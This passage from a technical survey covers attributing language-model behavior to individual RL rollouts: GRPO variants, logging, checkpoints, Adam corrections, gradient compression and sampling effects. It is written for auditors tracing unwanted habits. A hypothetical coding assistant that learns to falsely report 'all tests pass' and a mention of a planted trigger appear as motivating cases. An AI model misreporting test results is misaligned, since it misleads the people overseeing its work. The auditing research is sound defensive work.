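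Dropping the division by the group's standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, multiplies every score in a group by the same number, so it preserves the ranking within the group but can reverse the order of rollouts from different groups. Suppose one rollout is the only success among eight, and a rollout from another group is one of four successes among eight but has twice the alignment. With GRPO's advantages, their scores are 2.65 and 2.00 in units of the first rollout's alignment, so the lone success ranks higher. With Dr. GRPO's advantages, the scores are 0.875 and 1.00, which reverses the order.

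Dr. GRPO doesn't make the rollouts independent, because each reward still enters the group's mean. In the four-rollout example, the success's score becomes 0.0375 and removing it causes a drop of 0.019, again half. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), which compares each reward with the average of the others, doesn't make the rollouts independent either. Bay and Yearick show that its advantages are Dr. GRPO's multiplied by $G/(G-1)$. The "leave-one-out" in its name refers to the baseline, and removing a rollout from the group still changes the advantages of the rest.

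GRPO and Dr. GRPO runs can reach similar final accuracy even though their formulas would rank the same rollouts differently. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics for 80 steps reached 52.6% accuracy with standard GRPO, and 52.9% and 54.4% in two Dr. GRPO runs. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* reports averages of 40.0% for GRPO and 39.0% for Dr. GRPO on seven harder mathematics benchmarks.

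### Dividing by response length

Standard GRPO also divides each response's loss by its number of tokens, so the alignment in the score becomes an average over tokens instead of a sum. As a result, a short phrase in a long response can have almost no effect on the score. Suppose the words "all tests pass" contribute 0.5 to the summed alignment of a response with advantage 1. Ignoring the learning rate and averaging over the group, they add 0.005 to the score if the response has 100 tokens, but only 0.0005 if it has 1,000.

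Dr. GRPO replaces the response's length with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, so the phrase counts equally in both responses. This can change the ranking even within a group, which dropping the standard deviation cannot do.

Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that dividing by length favors short correct answers and long incorrect ones, because a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on math problems, Dr. GRPO produced substantially shorter incorrect answers than GRPO. Dr. GRPO changes both the length term and the standard deviation term, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. They also found the division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it, so an auditor has to check the code for PPO runs too.

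### Filtering silent groups

DAPO discards groups whose responses are all correct or all incorrect and samples more groups to fill the batch. The discarded groups would have had reward scores of zero, so no rollout loses credit directly. But a full batch of mixed groups usually produces a larger update than a batch in which nearly half the groups have zero advantages. The number of mixed groups also stays constant between updates, so it no longer makes the gradient's size vary, although other factors still do.

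The scores also depend on how the program replaces a group whose rewards are all equal. If it draws a new prompt, hard prompts still appear in the batch less often than prompts with a 50% success rate. If it resamples the same prompt until the rewards differ, every prompt is certain to contribute unless the policy always or never solves it. With groups of eight, this resampling raises the average weight of a prompt with a 5% success rate from about a quarter to about three quarters of the average weight of a prompt with a 50% success rate.

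Bay and Yearick simulated resampling of this kind on 6,000 prompts, each with its own one-parameter policy. Resampling improved performance on the hardest quarter of the prompts faster than GRPO or Dr. GRPO did, but required 3.5 times as much sampling. The simulation can't show how learning on one prompt affects another, because the prompts share no parameters.

Some programs may drop silent groups without replacing them and average over the rest. If 28 of 64 groups are silent, each remaining score is then about 1.8 times (64/36) what it would be if averaged over all 64. A rollout from a round with many silent groups would rank higher than an otherwise identical rollout from a round with few. To compute the scores correctly, an auditor needs to know how many groups each update averaged over.

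## Computing the score for a language model

Every version of the TracIn score requires the gradient of a rollout's log-probability at the parameters the model had when it was trained on that rollout. Training programs normally compute gradients for whole batches and then discard them, so an auditor has to recompute each rollout's gradient from records.

Nautiyal trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, for 1,000 GRPO updates. Each update used four prompts with four responses each, so the run produced 16,000 rollouts.

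### What to save during training

An auditor can't reconstruct most of the inputs afterwards, so the training program has to save them:

| Record | Why the score needs it |
|---|---|
| Prompt and response, as token numbers | To recompute the gradient (converting text back into tokens can split words differently) |
| Rewards, and the advantages the optimizer used | To weight the gradient, and to recompute a group's advantages without one response |
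| Log-probability of each token at sampling | To compute PPO's ratios and clipping |
| Group, batch and minibatch membership, in order | To find which updates used a rollout and how many rollouts each averaged over |
| Learning rate and any rescaling of the gradient | To get the size of each step |

The last row includes gradient-norm clipping, which many programs apply to the whole batch gradient. It is separate from PPO's clipping, and it shrinks every score in the update when the gradient's norm exceeds the limit.

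Nautiyal's logs stored only hashes, which are short codes that identify a text without containing it. He therefore couldn't compute gradients for the individual original rollouts, so he sampled new responses from a saved checkpoint instead.

Checkpoints take up much more space than the log. At four bytes per number, the parameters of this model take up 6 GB. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, stores two more numbers for each parameter, so a full checkpoint takes up 18 GB. Saving one before every update would take 18 TB, or 1.8 TB if saved every 10 updates.

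With a complete log, the auditor can recover the parameters between checkpoints by replaying the updates from the earlier one, although rounding differences may make the replayed values drift slightly from the originals.

A new run with a different random seed can't substitute for the original run. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on web text and arithmetic and scored the same blocks of training text in several runs. When the seed, batch size or optimizer differed, the correlation between two runs' rankings of the blocks was at most 0.09. In reinforcement learning, a new run also wouldn't contain the same rollouts.

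### From the log to a score

For each update, the auditor:

1. loads the parameters from just before the update;
2. computes the gradient of the target function at those parameters;
3. computes the gradient of each rollout's log-probability, one rollout at a time;
4. takes the dot product of the two gradients, multiplies it by the learning rate and the logged advantage, and divides by the number of rollouts in the batch;
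5. adds the result to the rollout's running total, in case other updates used the same rollout;
6. compares the sum of the batch's scores with the actual change in the target over the update.

Step 3 must use the same loss as training, including how it divides by length and which tokens it counts. Nautiyal used one function to compute the loss for both training and attribution, so the two calculations couldn't differ.

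In GRPO, one advantage usually applies to the whole response, so the auditor can store the unweighted gradient and multiply it by the advantage later. The auditor can then compare frozen and recomputed advantages without computing new gradients. If different tokens have different advantages, as they can in PPO, the auditor has to multiply each token's gradient by its advantage before adding the gradients up.

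Garima and colleagues suggest the comparison in step 6 as a test of the first-order approximation. It can also expose mistakes, such as a wrong sign or a missing KL term. However, it only tests the total, so it can miss errors in individual scores that cancel each other out.

Most software returns the average gradient of a batch, so getting a separate gradient for each example takes extra work. But the calculations are independent, and *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that they can run fully in parallel.

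If the auditor already knows the target, forward-mode automatic differentiation can compute gradient alignment without computing the rollouts' gradients. Gradient alignment is the rate at which a rollout's log-probability changes as the parameters move along the target's gradient, and forward-mode differentiation computes this rate during an ordinary pass through the response. It also gives a value for each token, which shows how much that token contributes to the score. However, each new target requires another pass over all the rollouts.

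### Sparse checkpoints

Without a replay, the auditor has to evaluate gradients at a checkpoint from before or after the update. TracInCP uses the first checkpoint after the update. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) points out that using evenly spaced checkpoints effectively treats several batches as one update.

The one-parameter policy from the plain policy-gradient case shows how large the error can be. Its correct scores added up to 0.59 over about 100 updates that all rewarded the same response. The table shows the total computed from fewer checkpoints.

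| Checkpoint spacing | Using the one before | Using the one after | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 updates | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| 50 updates | 1.41 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| 100 updates | 2.50 | 0.10 | 1.30 |

The alignment shrinks as the response becomes more likely, so earlier checkpoints give scores that are too high and later ones give scores that are too low. Averaging the earlier and later scores works well here at a checkpoint spacing of 10 because the alignment changes smoothly, but it would probably help less in a noisy run.

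According to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), practitioners often use only the last checkpoint because using several adds substantial overhead. In this example, the last checkpoint alone would recover about a sixth of the total and give every rollout the same score, although the first rollout contributed about 25 times as much as the last.

Lee and colleagues tested a score computed from a single checkpoint on stretches of 100 training steps. They removed sets of text blocks, retrained from the same checkpoint, and compared the predicted changes in loss with the actual ones. The rank correlation was close to zero. MAGIC, which follows each block's effect through every later update, reached 0.57 to 0.99. Because MAGIC both uses the parameters at every step and accounts for later updates, the comparison doesn't show how much of the failure came from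 using one checkpoint.

MAGIC also has problems over long runs. Over 30,518 steps, 44.7% of its scores overflowed. Limiting their growth prevented the overflow, but the scores' correlation with retraining was only 0.17 to 0.22.

Garima and colleagues recommend placing checkpoints where the loss falls steadily, and more where it falls fast. They advise against placing them at the very beginning of training, when the loss fluctuates, and find that checkpoints after convergence add little. An auditor of a policy-gradient run can't skip the beginning, since an unwanted behavior may start in the first few rounds. It seems safer to save checkpoints at even intervals, measure the target at each one later, and replay the intervals where it changed most.

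If the checkpoint comes from a different round than the samples, PPO's loss would compute its ratios from that checkpoint's probabilities, which may already be far from those of the sampling policy. Clipping could then remove tokens that training used. It is better to multiply the plain log-probability gradient by the logged advantage and estimate the effect of clipping separately.

### Adam's steps

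A dot product between raw gradients is correct for plain gradient descent, but Adam takes a different step. For an update that raises the objective, Adam's rule is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta_t \, \frac{\hat{m}_t}{\sqrt{\hat{v}_t} + \epsilon}$$

where $\hat{m}_t$ is a running average of recent gradients, $\hat{v}_t$ is a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The division is separate for each parameter, so parameters whose gradients are usually small get relatively larger steps.

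This rescaling can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose a model has two parameters, a rollout's advantage-weighted gradient is (0.02, 0.5), and the target's gradient is (1, −0.1). The dot product is 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03, so the rollout seems to lower the target. If $\sqrt{\hat{v}_t}$ is (0.01, 1), Adam rescales the rollout's gradient to (2, 0.5). The dot product becomes 2 − 0.05 = +1.95, so the rollout raises the target.

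The running average in $\hat{m}_t$, called momentum, also spreads a rollout's effect over time. With the common setting $\beta_1 = 0.9$, 10% of a gradient's weight goes into the current update, 9% into the next, 8.1% into the one after that, and so on. After seven updates, the rollout has had about half its effect. In a run with one update per round, the other half comes in later rounds.

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, adapted TracIn to Adam in order to choose data for fine-tuning language models. They replaced the training example's gradient with the step Adam would take if that example were the whole batch:

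$$\Gamma(z) = \frac{\beta_1 m + (1 - \beta_1)\, g_z}{\sqrt{\beta_2 v + (1 - \beta_2)\, g_z^2}}$$

Here $g_z$ is the example's gradient, $m$ and $v$ are Adam's saved averages, and $\beta_2$ does for $v$ what $\beta_1$ does for $m$. The formula leaves out $\epsilon$ and Adam's bias correction, which matters mainly early in training. Selecting 5% of the data with this score gave a three-benchmark average of 49.3 using four checkpoints and 47.8 using one, compared with 46.0 for random selection.

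LESS selects data for future training, so its formula needs a change before it can divide a past update among the rollouts that produced it. If every rollout in a GRPO group has zero advantage, $g_z$ is zero for each of them. But $\Gamma(z)$ isn't zero, because it still contains $\beta_1 m$, the momentum left by earlier rollouts, so the unchanged formula would credit these rollouts with the effect of earlier ones.

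An auditor can instead follow each gradient through the momentum. With $g_i$ for the rollout's log-probability gradient and $B$ for the batch size, the score becomes

$$\frac{A_i}{B} \; g_i \cdot \sum_{k \ge 0} \eta_{t+k} \, (1-\beta_1)\,\beta_1^k \, \frac{\nabla f(\theta_{t+k})}{\sqrt{\hat{v}_{t+k}} + \epsilon}$$

again without the early-training correction. Silent rollouts now score zero, and the scores add up to the first-order effect of Adam's steps. The rescaling applies to the target's gradient, so each rollout's own gradient needs computing only once. AdamW, a common version of Adam, also shrinks all the parameters slightly at each step, and that part of the change belongs to no rollout.

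### How much the optimizer matters

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu et al., 2026) sorts the errors of methods like these into three levels. Config-level errors come from a formula that doesn't match the actual training procedure. Algorithm-level errors come from approximations such as the first-order expansion. System-level errors, which were relatively small, come from rounding and from computations that vary between runs.

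The largest config-level error came from assuming plain gradient descent when the optimizer was AdamW. The researchers compared two methods that both estimate the leave-one-out effect with later batches held fixed. SGD-influence assumes plain gradient descent throughout, while their own AdamW-influence follows a removed example's effect through the parameters and both of Adam's averages. They then removed individual examples from single updates, repeated the rest of training, and measured the rank correlation with the actual effects:

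| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier (CNN) | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| Small image classifier (CNN) | 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Matching the optimizer helped in every setting, but the learning rate mattered about as much. A larger step adds more first-order error, and the errors accumulate until the end of training. The Llama run had only 64 updates (512 training examples in batches of eight), yet the correlation was just 0.276 at the highest learning rate. Nautiyal used a similar rate, 0.000005, for 1,000 updates, so an estimate of an early rollout's effect on the final model could be quite poor.

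TracIn avoids this accumulation because it estimates only the immediate effect of each update. The optimizer is probably a bigger concern for TracIn, since the optimizer's share of the error grew as fewer updates remained. With very few updates left, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested on small image classifiers.

The best horizon also depended on the learning rate when Deng and colleagues used the scores to choose training data. For a small digit classifier, looking 5 updates ahead worked best at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. All these experiments used fixed datasets, and Deng and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work.

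### Compressing the gradients

One gradient of a 1.5-billion-parameter model takes 6 GB in 32-bit numbers, so storing one for each of 16,000 rollouts would take 96 TB. If the auditor knows the target, they can compute each dot product immediately and discard the gradient. Storage becomes a problem when the auditor wants to try new targets later.

The usual solution is a much shorter vector that approximately preserves dot products. Garima and colleagues multiply each gradient by a random matrix $G$ with $d$ rows, scaled so that

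$$\mathbb{E}\big[(G g) \cdot (G h)\big] = g \cdot h$$

for any two gradients $g$ and $h$. A dense matrix is slow to apply to a gradient this long. Nautiyal used CountSketch, which randomly assigns every entry of the gradient to one of 65,536 buckets, gives it a random sign, and adds up each bucket. Each sketch takes about 262 kB, so all 16,000 fit in 4.2 GB. The target and the rollouts must use the same buckets and signs.

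To save space, Xia and colleagues trained with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices, so each gradient had less than 2% as many entries as the model has parameters. They then projected each gradient down to 8,192 numbers. The gradients for about 270,000 examples at four checkpoints took up 17.7 GB at two bytes per number, and computing them took 48 hours on one A100 GPU. For an auditor, using LoRA gradients is exact only if the original run also trained just the LoRA matrices.

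Compression adds random error to each score. For two gradients that are nearly unrelated, the error in their cosine (the dot product after scaling both to length 1) has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$:

| Numbers kept | Typical error in the cosine | Likely highest error among 16,000 unrelated rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| 8,192 | 0.011 | 0.04 |
| 65,536 | 0.004 | 0.016 |

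The last column matters for a ranking because some of the highest scores will be high by chance. Nautiyal decided against compressing further to 128 numbers because an error of 0.09 would have been about as large as the signal. The error in a dot product also grows with the lengths of both gradients, so rollouts with large gradients are more likely to reach the top by chance.

Keeping only some of the parameters is simpler but riskier. An earlier version of Nautiyal's code kept the first 65,536 and missed the behavior entirely. Deng and colleagues had to keep a random subset because AdamW-influence rescales each parameter separately at every later step, which can't be done after a projection mixes them together. For GPT-2 they averaged over 10 subsets of 512 parameters. Random subsets may work when many parameters contribute to the effect, but they could easily miss a behavior that depends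 on a few. The momentum formula doesn't require a subset, since the auditor can rescale the target's gradient before compressing it.

Some layers also give more useful scores than others. Li and colleagues scored images from a diffusion model using one group of parameters at a time, and found that the scores from some groups predicted the effect of removing training data far better than those from others, so they learn a weight for each group. The weights may help to find relevant examples, but the weighted scores no longer add up to the change in the target.

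### Dot product or cosine

A dot product depends on the lengths of the gradients as well as their directions. Suppose the target's gradient has length 1. A rollout with a gradient of length 10 and a cosine of 0.1 scores 1.0, while one with length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 scores 0.8. The first rollout ranks higher, even though the second rollout's gradient is much more closely aligned with the target's.

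Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that TracIn and similar methods overlook influential examples. When a model already predicts an example confidently, the example's loss and gradient are small, so its score is small too. In one test, they added 150 images of handwritten digits to 10,000 other training images. Existing methods consistently failed to rank these digits as highly influential on test digits. Rescaling the gradients improved a standard measure of ranking quality by up to 25 times.

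Gradient aggregated similarity (GAS) is essentially TracInCP with cosines in place of dot products. Xia and colleagues chose the cosine for a different reason, to avoid favoring short examples. Their loss averages over tokens, which tends to give longer responses smaller gradients, so the dot product strongly favored short ones. Selecting data with the dot product led to markedly worse models.

In a policy-gradient run, the cosine keeps the advantage's sign but discards its size, which the optimizer used, because multiplying a gradient by a positive number doesn't change its direction. A lone success in a GRPO group has a much larger advantage than each failure, but the cosine gives both the same weight. An auditor can restore this difference by multiplying the cosine by the advantage's absolute value, though the score still ignores the gradient's length.

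The dot product remains the right choice for measuring how much each rollout moved the target. A short response with a larger gradient did move the parameters more, and another rollout of a habit that was already nearly certain did change little. The cosine is more useful for finding rollouts that pushed in the target's direction, however weakly. Its scores don't add up to the change in the target, so they can't show what share of the change came from a given rollout.

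## A bandit example of what fixed rollouts leave out

The updates that used a rollout also change what the policy samples next. The TracIn score leaves out this *sampling effect*, which can be larger than the immediate effect and have the opposite sign.

Suppose, in an invented example, that an early rollout lowers the target by 0.02. The same update raises the chance of a certain later rollout from 5% to 15%, and training on that later rollout would raise the target by 0.5. The early rollout's TracIn score is −0.02, but its expected full effect is

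$$-0.02 + (0.15 - 0.05) \times 0.5 = +0.03$$

Removing the early rollout because of its negative score would therefore raise the target at first but lower it on average by the end.

Something like this could happen to the invented coding assistant. In an early rollout, it honestly reports that a test failed and earns a high reward. Training on that rollout makes the assistant slightly less likely to say "all tests pass", but also teaches it to end its answers with a test report. Later rollouts then have more opportunities to include a false report.

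If the later rollout appears, its TracIn score is +0.5, and the two scores add up to the actual rise of 0.48, as they should in a plain run. But the total doesn't show that the early update raises the later rollout's chance of appearing from 5% to 15%.

### Replaying the log or collecting new data

Amit Kiran Rege's *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (April 2026) distinguishes two ways to ask what would have happened if training had given one rollout a different weight. *Replay* trains the altered policy on the later rollouts in the log. *New collection*, which Rege calls conditional intervention, lets the altered policy sample its own later rollouts. Both keep the history up to and including the rollout in question, so a weight of zero means that the rollout happened but the policy didn't learn from it.

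In both cases, the rollout's influence is the rate at which the final target changes as its weight increases, so a positive influence means that more weight would raise the target. With a fixed dataset, the two methods agree on average because the policy can't affect which data come next. In policy-gradient training, they differ by a correction:

$$I_{\text{new}} = \mathbb{E}[I_{\text{replay}}] + \sum_{c} \dot{Q}(c) \, F(c)$$

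Here $c$ is a possible continuation, meaning everything the policy might sample during the rest of the run. $\dot{Q}(c)$ is the rate at which the probability of $c$ changes with the rollout's weight, and $F(c)$ is the target's final value after the original policy trains on $c$. The first term averages the replay influence over the continuations the original run could have had. It contains the *optimization effect*, the part of a rollout's influence that passes through later updates on fixed data. The second term is the sampling effect.

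The probabilities of all continuations sum to 1, so the changes $\dot{Q}(c)$ sum to zero. The correction therefore depends only on differences between continuations. It is zero if the rollout doesn't affect later sampling, or if every continuation leads to the same final target. In the opening example, it corresponds to the 10-point change in probability times the difference of 0.5.

### When the log can supply the correction

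Rege proves that replay can't supply this correction in general, even if the auditor knows the original probability of every continuation and can replay all of them at every weight.

The proof uses a run with two rounds. The first round leaves the learner with a single number, $\theta$, which is 0 in the original run and $\epsilon$ if the first update's weight changes by $\epsilon$. In the second round, the environment returns 1 with probability $\sigma(\gamma\theta)$ and 0 otherwise, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\gamma$ is a property of the environment. The target is the number the environment returns.

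In the original run, the second round is a fair coin flip, whatever the value of $\gamma$. Replaying a recorded 1 or 0 always gives the same value, so the replay influence is zero. With newly collected data, the influence is $\gamma/4$, which is +1 when $\gamma = 4$ and −1 when $\gamma = -4$, although the two environments produce identical logs and replays.

This proof depends on an environment that reacts to the learner's internal state in an unknown way. The correction becomes recoverable if the learner affects later data only through its actions and the auditor can compute the probability of each action. For any continuation,

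$$\frac{Q_{\text{altered}}(c)}{Q_{\text{original}}(c)} = \prod_{s} \frac{\pi_{\text{altered}}(a_s \mid x_s)}{\pi_{\text{original}}(a_s \mid x_s)}$$

where the product runs over the later actions $a_s$ and the situations $x_s$ in which the learner took them. The probabilities of the situations and rewards are the same on both sides of the fraction, so they cancel. Replay provides the altered policy at each step. Weighting each replayed outcome by this ratio then gives the average result of new collection, provided the original policy could have produced every continuation that the altered one can.

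Language-model training often meets this condition because prompts usually come from a dataset, the policy assigns a computable probability to every response, and a fixed program or model calculates the reward. The condition may not hold if the developers retrain the reward model during the run in response to the policy's behavior. Rege shows that the correction becomes unrecoverable again when the prompts or rewards depend on the learner's state in an unknown way.

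Even when the condition holds, one log may not be enough, because the theorem assumes that the auditor knows the average over all continuations and a training run provides only one of them. The ratios can also vary enormously. Suppose a change to one early rollout moves the log-probability of each of 300,000 later responses by 0.01, up or down at random. The logarithm of the combined ratio then has a standard deviation of about 5.5, so a continuation's weight could easily be 200 times too large or too small.

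Liu and colleagues use the same information in a more practical estimator, RL-IF, which follows a small change in the parameters through later rounds. At each round, one term tracks how the change affects updates on the recorded data, and another uses the gradients of the recorded actions' log-probabilities to estimate how the change affects sampling. RL-IF needs only one run because it uses the recorded batch in place of all the batches the policy might have sampled, but this substitution adds noise.

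### The two-armed bandit

In a two-armed bandit, the learner repeatedly chooses between two options, called arms, and receives a reward of 0 or 1. Let $p$ be the probability of choosing arm 1. Rege's learner updates it by the rule

$$\text{logit}(p_{\text{new}}) = \text{logit}(p) + \eta R \times \begin{cases} 1/p & \text{after choosing arm 1} \\ -1/(1-p) & \text{after choosing arm 0} \end{cases}$$

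where $\text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $R$ is the reward. Dividing by the chosen arm's probability compensates for the fact that the learner tries an unlikely arm less often. The target is the probability of arm 1 after two rounds.

The learner starts with $p = 1/4$. In the first round it chooses arm 1, receives a reward of 1 and updates with a learning rate of $(\log 3)/4$, or about 0.27. This raises $p$ to exactly 1/2. In the second round, arm 1 always gives a reward. For this round, the proof requires a learning rate above 1 and requires arm 2 to give a reward almost every time. A learning rate of 1.5 and a 95% chance of a reward from arm 2 meet these requirements and give the following results.

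| Second round | Probability | Final $p$ | Replay influence of the first update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1, reward 1 | 50% | 0.953 | −0.025 |
| Arm 0, reward 1 | 47.5% | 0.047 | −0.025 |
| Arm 0, reward 0 | 2.5% | 0.500 | +0.275 |

The average replay influence is −0.017, so according to replay, the first update made arm 1 less likely in the end. This happens because the second step is large and depends strongly on $p$. If $p$ were 0.51 instead of 0.50 before the second round, a rewarded choice of arm 1 would raise the logit by 2.94 instead of 3. The smaller step more than cancels the higher starting logit, so $p$ ends at 0.952 instead of 0.953. A rewarded choice of arm 0 would lower the logit by more than it would from 0.50, which also leaves $p$ slightly lower.

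With new collection, the influence is +0.225. The first update makes the learner more likely to choose arm 1 in the second round, and that choice affects the final $p$ far more than the small changes within each row do. The final $p$ is 0.953 after choosing arm 1 and 0.070 on average after choosing arm 0, a difference of 0.883. Increasing the first update's weight raises the chance of choosing arm 1 at a rate of 0.275, so the correction is 0.275 × 0.883 = 0.242. Adding this to −0.017 gives +0.225.

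Removing the first update altogether leads to the same conclusion. On average, the update lowered the final probability by 0.012 when estimated by replay, but raised it by 0.223 when estimated by new collection. An auditor who knew the environment could calculate the correction here, because the probabilities of both arms are known.

Rege's verbal explanation of this result doesn't match the calculation. In the explanation, a learner chooses the worse arm, receives a reward of zero, and is therefore pushed toward the better arm, a correction that replay supposedly misses. But the update rule multiplies the step by the reward, so a reward of zero leaves the policy unchanged, and changing that round's weight has no effect under either method. The proof in the appendix instead begins with a rewarded choice of the better arm.

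The theorem is still correct. The verbal account might also describe an algorithm with a baseline, where a reward of zero can produce a negative advantage and push the policy away from the chosen arm. But the bandit example doesn't show this, so it isn't evidence that replay leaves out the benefit of punished mistakes.

The example also needs an unusually large step, since one update takes $p$ from 0.5 to 0.95. Plain policy gradient doesn't divide by the action's probability, so this sign reversal is harder to produce. For a single-logit policy, a rewarded second update reverses the first update's effect under replay only if the learning rate times the advantage exceeds $1/(p(1-p))$, which is at least 4.

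### TracIn on the same bandit

TracIn is cruder than replay because it doesn't follow an update's effect through later updates, even those on recorded data. In the bandit example, this omission helps. The first update raises the logit by 1.099, and the target's derivative with respect to the logit is 0.1875 at $p = 1/4$, so the TracIn score is their product, +0.206.

| Method | What it follows after the first update | Result |
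|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Nothing | +0.206 |
| Replay | Later updates on recorded data | −0.017 |
| New collection | Later updates and later sampling | +0.225 |

TracIn gets the sign right and comes close to the full influence, while replay, the more elaborate method, gets the sign wrong. So a sign error in replay does not imply one in TracIn. TracIn's accuracy here is partly luck, because it ignores a negative optimization effect and a positive sampling effect that partly cancel. In the opening example, where the early rollout had an immediate effect of −0.02, TracIn gets the sign wrong.

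The second step is too large for a first-order estimate, so this bandit would be a poor test of TracIn's accuracy. If the learner chooses arm 1, TracIn gives that update a score of +0.75, although $p$ rises by only 0.45.

### How large the gap can get

Hu and colleagues warn that ignoring the sampling effect may produce errors that compound exponentially over rounds, but they don't derive a growth rate or show that this happens in real runs.

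Liu and colleagues derive an upper limit on the accumulated gap. In their analysis, each later round multiplies a change in the parameters by a matrix, and the sampling effect alters that matrix by a relative amount of up to $\rho$. If $\rho$ is the same in all $H$ later rounds, the gap is at most $(1+\rho)^H - 1$ times a bound on how far later updates alone can carry the change. With $\rho = 0.05$ and 300 rounds, this factor is over 2 million.

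The limit is much lower if the learning rate falls in proportion to the number of rounds since the rollout. The factor is then $e^{\alpha} H^{\alpha} - 1$, where $\alpha$ depends on the initial learning rate and the size of the gradients. With $\alpha = 0.05$, it is 0.40 after 300 rounds. Both figures are worst cases, so neither shows how large the gap usually is. Liu and colleagues list a single learning rate of 0.000005 for the 300 rounds of their language-model experiment, so the smaller limit doesn't clearly apply to it. They found the sampling effect negligible in some control tasks but not in all, and they say it is an open question when the effect dominates.

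Rege reaches a more optimistic result for the bandit. If $p$ always stays between $c$ and $1-c$, and no learning rate exceeds $c/(1-c)$, then

$$|I_{\text{new}} - \mathbb{E}[I_{\text{replay}}]| \le \frac{L\,(T-t)}{16c^3}\; \eta_t \sum_{u=t+1}^{T} \eta_u$$

Here $t$ is the round of the update, $T$ is the last round, and $L$ is an upper bound on how fast the target changes with $p$. The gap scales with the square of the learning rate, while the direct effect of an update scales with the learning rate itself. So for a fixed number of rounds, halving all the learning rates halves the gap relative to the direct effect.

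The result is less reassuring for long runs and rare actions. The next table shows the bound when the target is $p$ itself, so $L = 1$.

| Lowest probability $c$ | Learning rate | Later rounds | Limit on the gap | Limit on the update's direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0008 | 0.0125 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.078 | 0.0125 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 62.5 | 0.25 |

With one later round and moderate probabilities, the bound guarantees that replay is accurate. With ten later rounds, it already allows a gap larger than the direct effect. In the last row, the bound is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 1.

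The bound is an upper limit, so the actual gap can be small even when the bound is large. Rege breaks the gap down by round, and a round contributes only if the change in the policy has survived until then, the change alters what the policy samples, and the sampled outcomes lead to different final targets. This suggests a compromise between replay and new collection. An auditor could let the altered policy sample its own data for the next few rounds and then return to the original sampling probabilities. The error is the sum of the contributions from the rounds after the switch.

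### Do language models meet the small-step condition?

Language-model training probably takes small enough steps in most rounds, but it doesn't keep probabilities away from 0 and 1. If a model chooses among 100,000 tokens, their average probability is 0.00001, while most generated tokens in the DCPO experiment had a probability above 0.9. No published study appears to have checked Rege's conditions during language-model training, and the theorem covers only a two-armed bandit.

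The factor of $1/c^3$ partly reflects the bandit's update rule, which divides by the probability of the chosen arm. For plain policy gradient with a single logit, the same rewards, and learning rates of at most 4, the same argument gives a bound of $L(T-t)\,\eta_t \sum \eta_u / 4$, which doesn't contain $c$. A low probability therefore doesn't by itself invalidate the small-step argument. But the bound still grows with the number of later rounds, and training usually needs many rounds to make a rare behavior common.

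A hypothetical training run shows how much fixed rollouts can leave out. The policy has a single logit that controls the probability $p$ of a behavior. The behavior earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and training subtracts the batch's average reward. With learning rate $\eta$, each round raises the logit by $\eta\,p(1-p)$ on average, which is about $0.001\eta$ when $p$ is 0.1% and $0.09\eta$ when $p$ is 10%.

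When the behavior's probability is 0.1%, one rollout of it in a batch of 1,000 contributes about as much progress as an average round. Removing that rollout therefore delays everything that follows by about one round. By the time the behavior reaches 10%, a one-round delay lowers the logit by $0.09\eta$, 90 times the rollout's original effect.

With the logit as the target, the effect stays at $0.001\eta$ under both TracIn and replay. The advantages in each recorded batch average zero, so for this policy each batch raises the logit by the same amount, whatever the logit's starting value. The growth comes entirely from sampling, because a policy that shows the behavior slightly more often also produces more rewarded examples of it.

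With a smaller learning rate, training needs more rounds to reach 10%, but the effect still grows by a factor of about 90. Rege's result doesn't rule this out because it applies when the learning rate falls and the number of rounds stays the same. With GRPO's advantages and groups of eight responses, the factor would be about 79.

The growth is multiplicative, which fits Hu and colleagues' concern, but it stops when the behavior reaches 50%, where the factor peaks at about 250. The factor then falls as further progress slows. By the time the behavior reaches 99.9%, the factor is back to about 1 because the delayed run has almost caught up. The size of the sampling effect therefore depends on both how rare the behavior was at the start and when the auditor measures the target.

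These factors describe average progress, and real runs would vary around it. At a probability of 0.1%, about 37% of batches of 1,000 would contain no example of the behavior. A behavior that the policy never produces cannot be rewarded, and Nautiyal reports that reinforcement learning alone did not plant his trigger. A language model can also learn a behavior from rollouts of other behaviors that depend on the same parameters, which would make any one early example less important than in this run.

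An auditor who suspects that an early rollout started a rare habit can therefore test this better by returning to the checkpoint from just before the rollout's first update and continuing training several times with the rollout and several times without it, letting each copy of the policy sample its own data. The rollout's TracIn score and a replay of the log without it are not reliable substitutes. The continuations have to run at least until the habit becomes common, because most of the difference may appear only then.

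## Control tasks in which scores were checked by retraining

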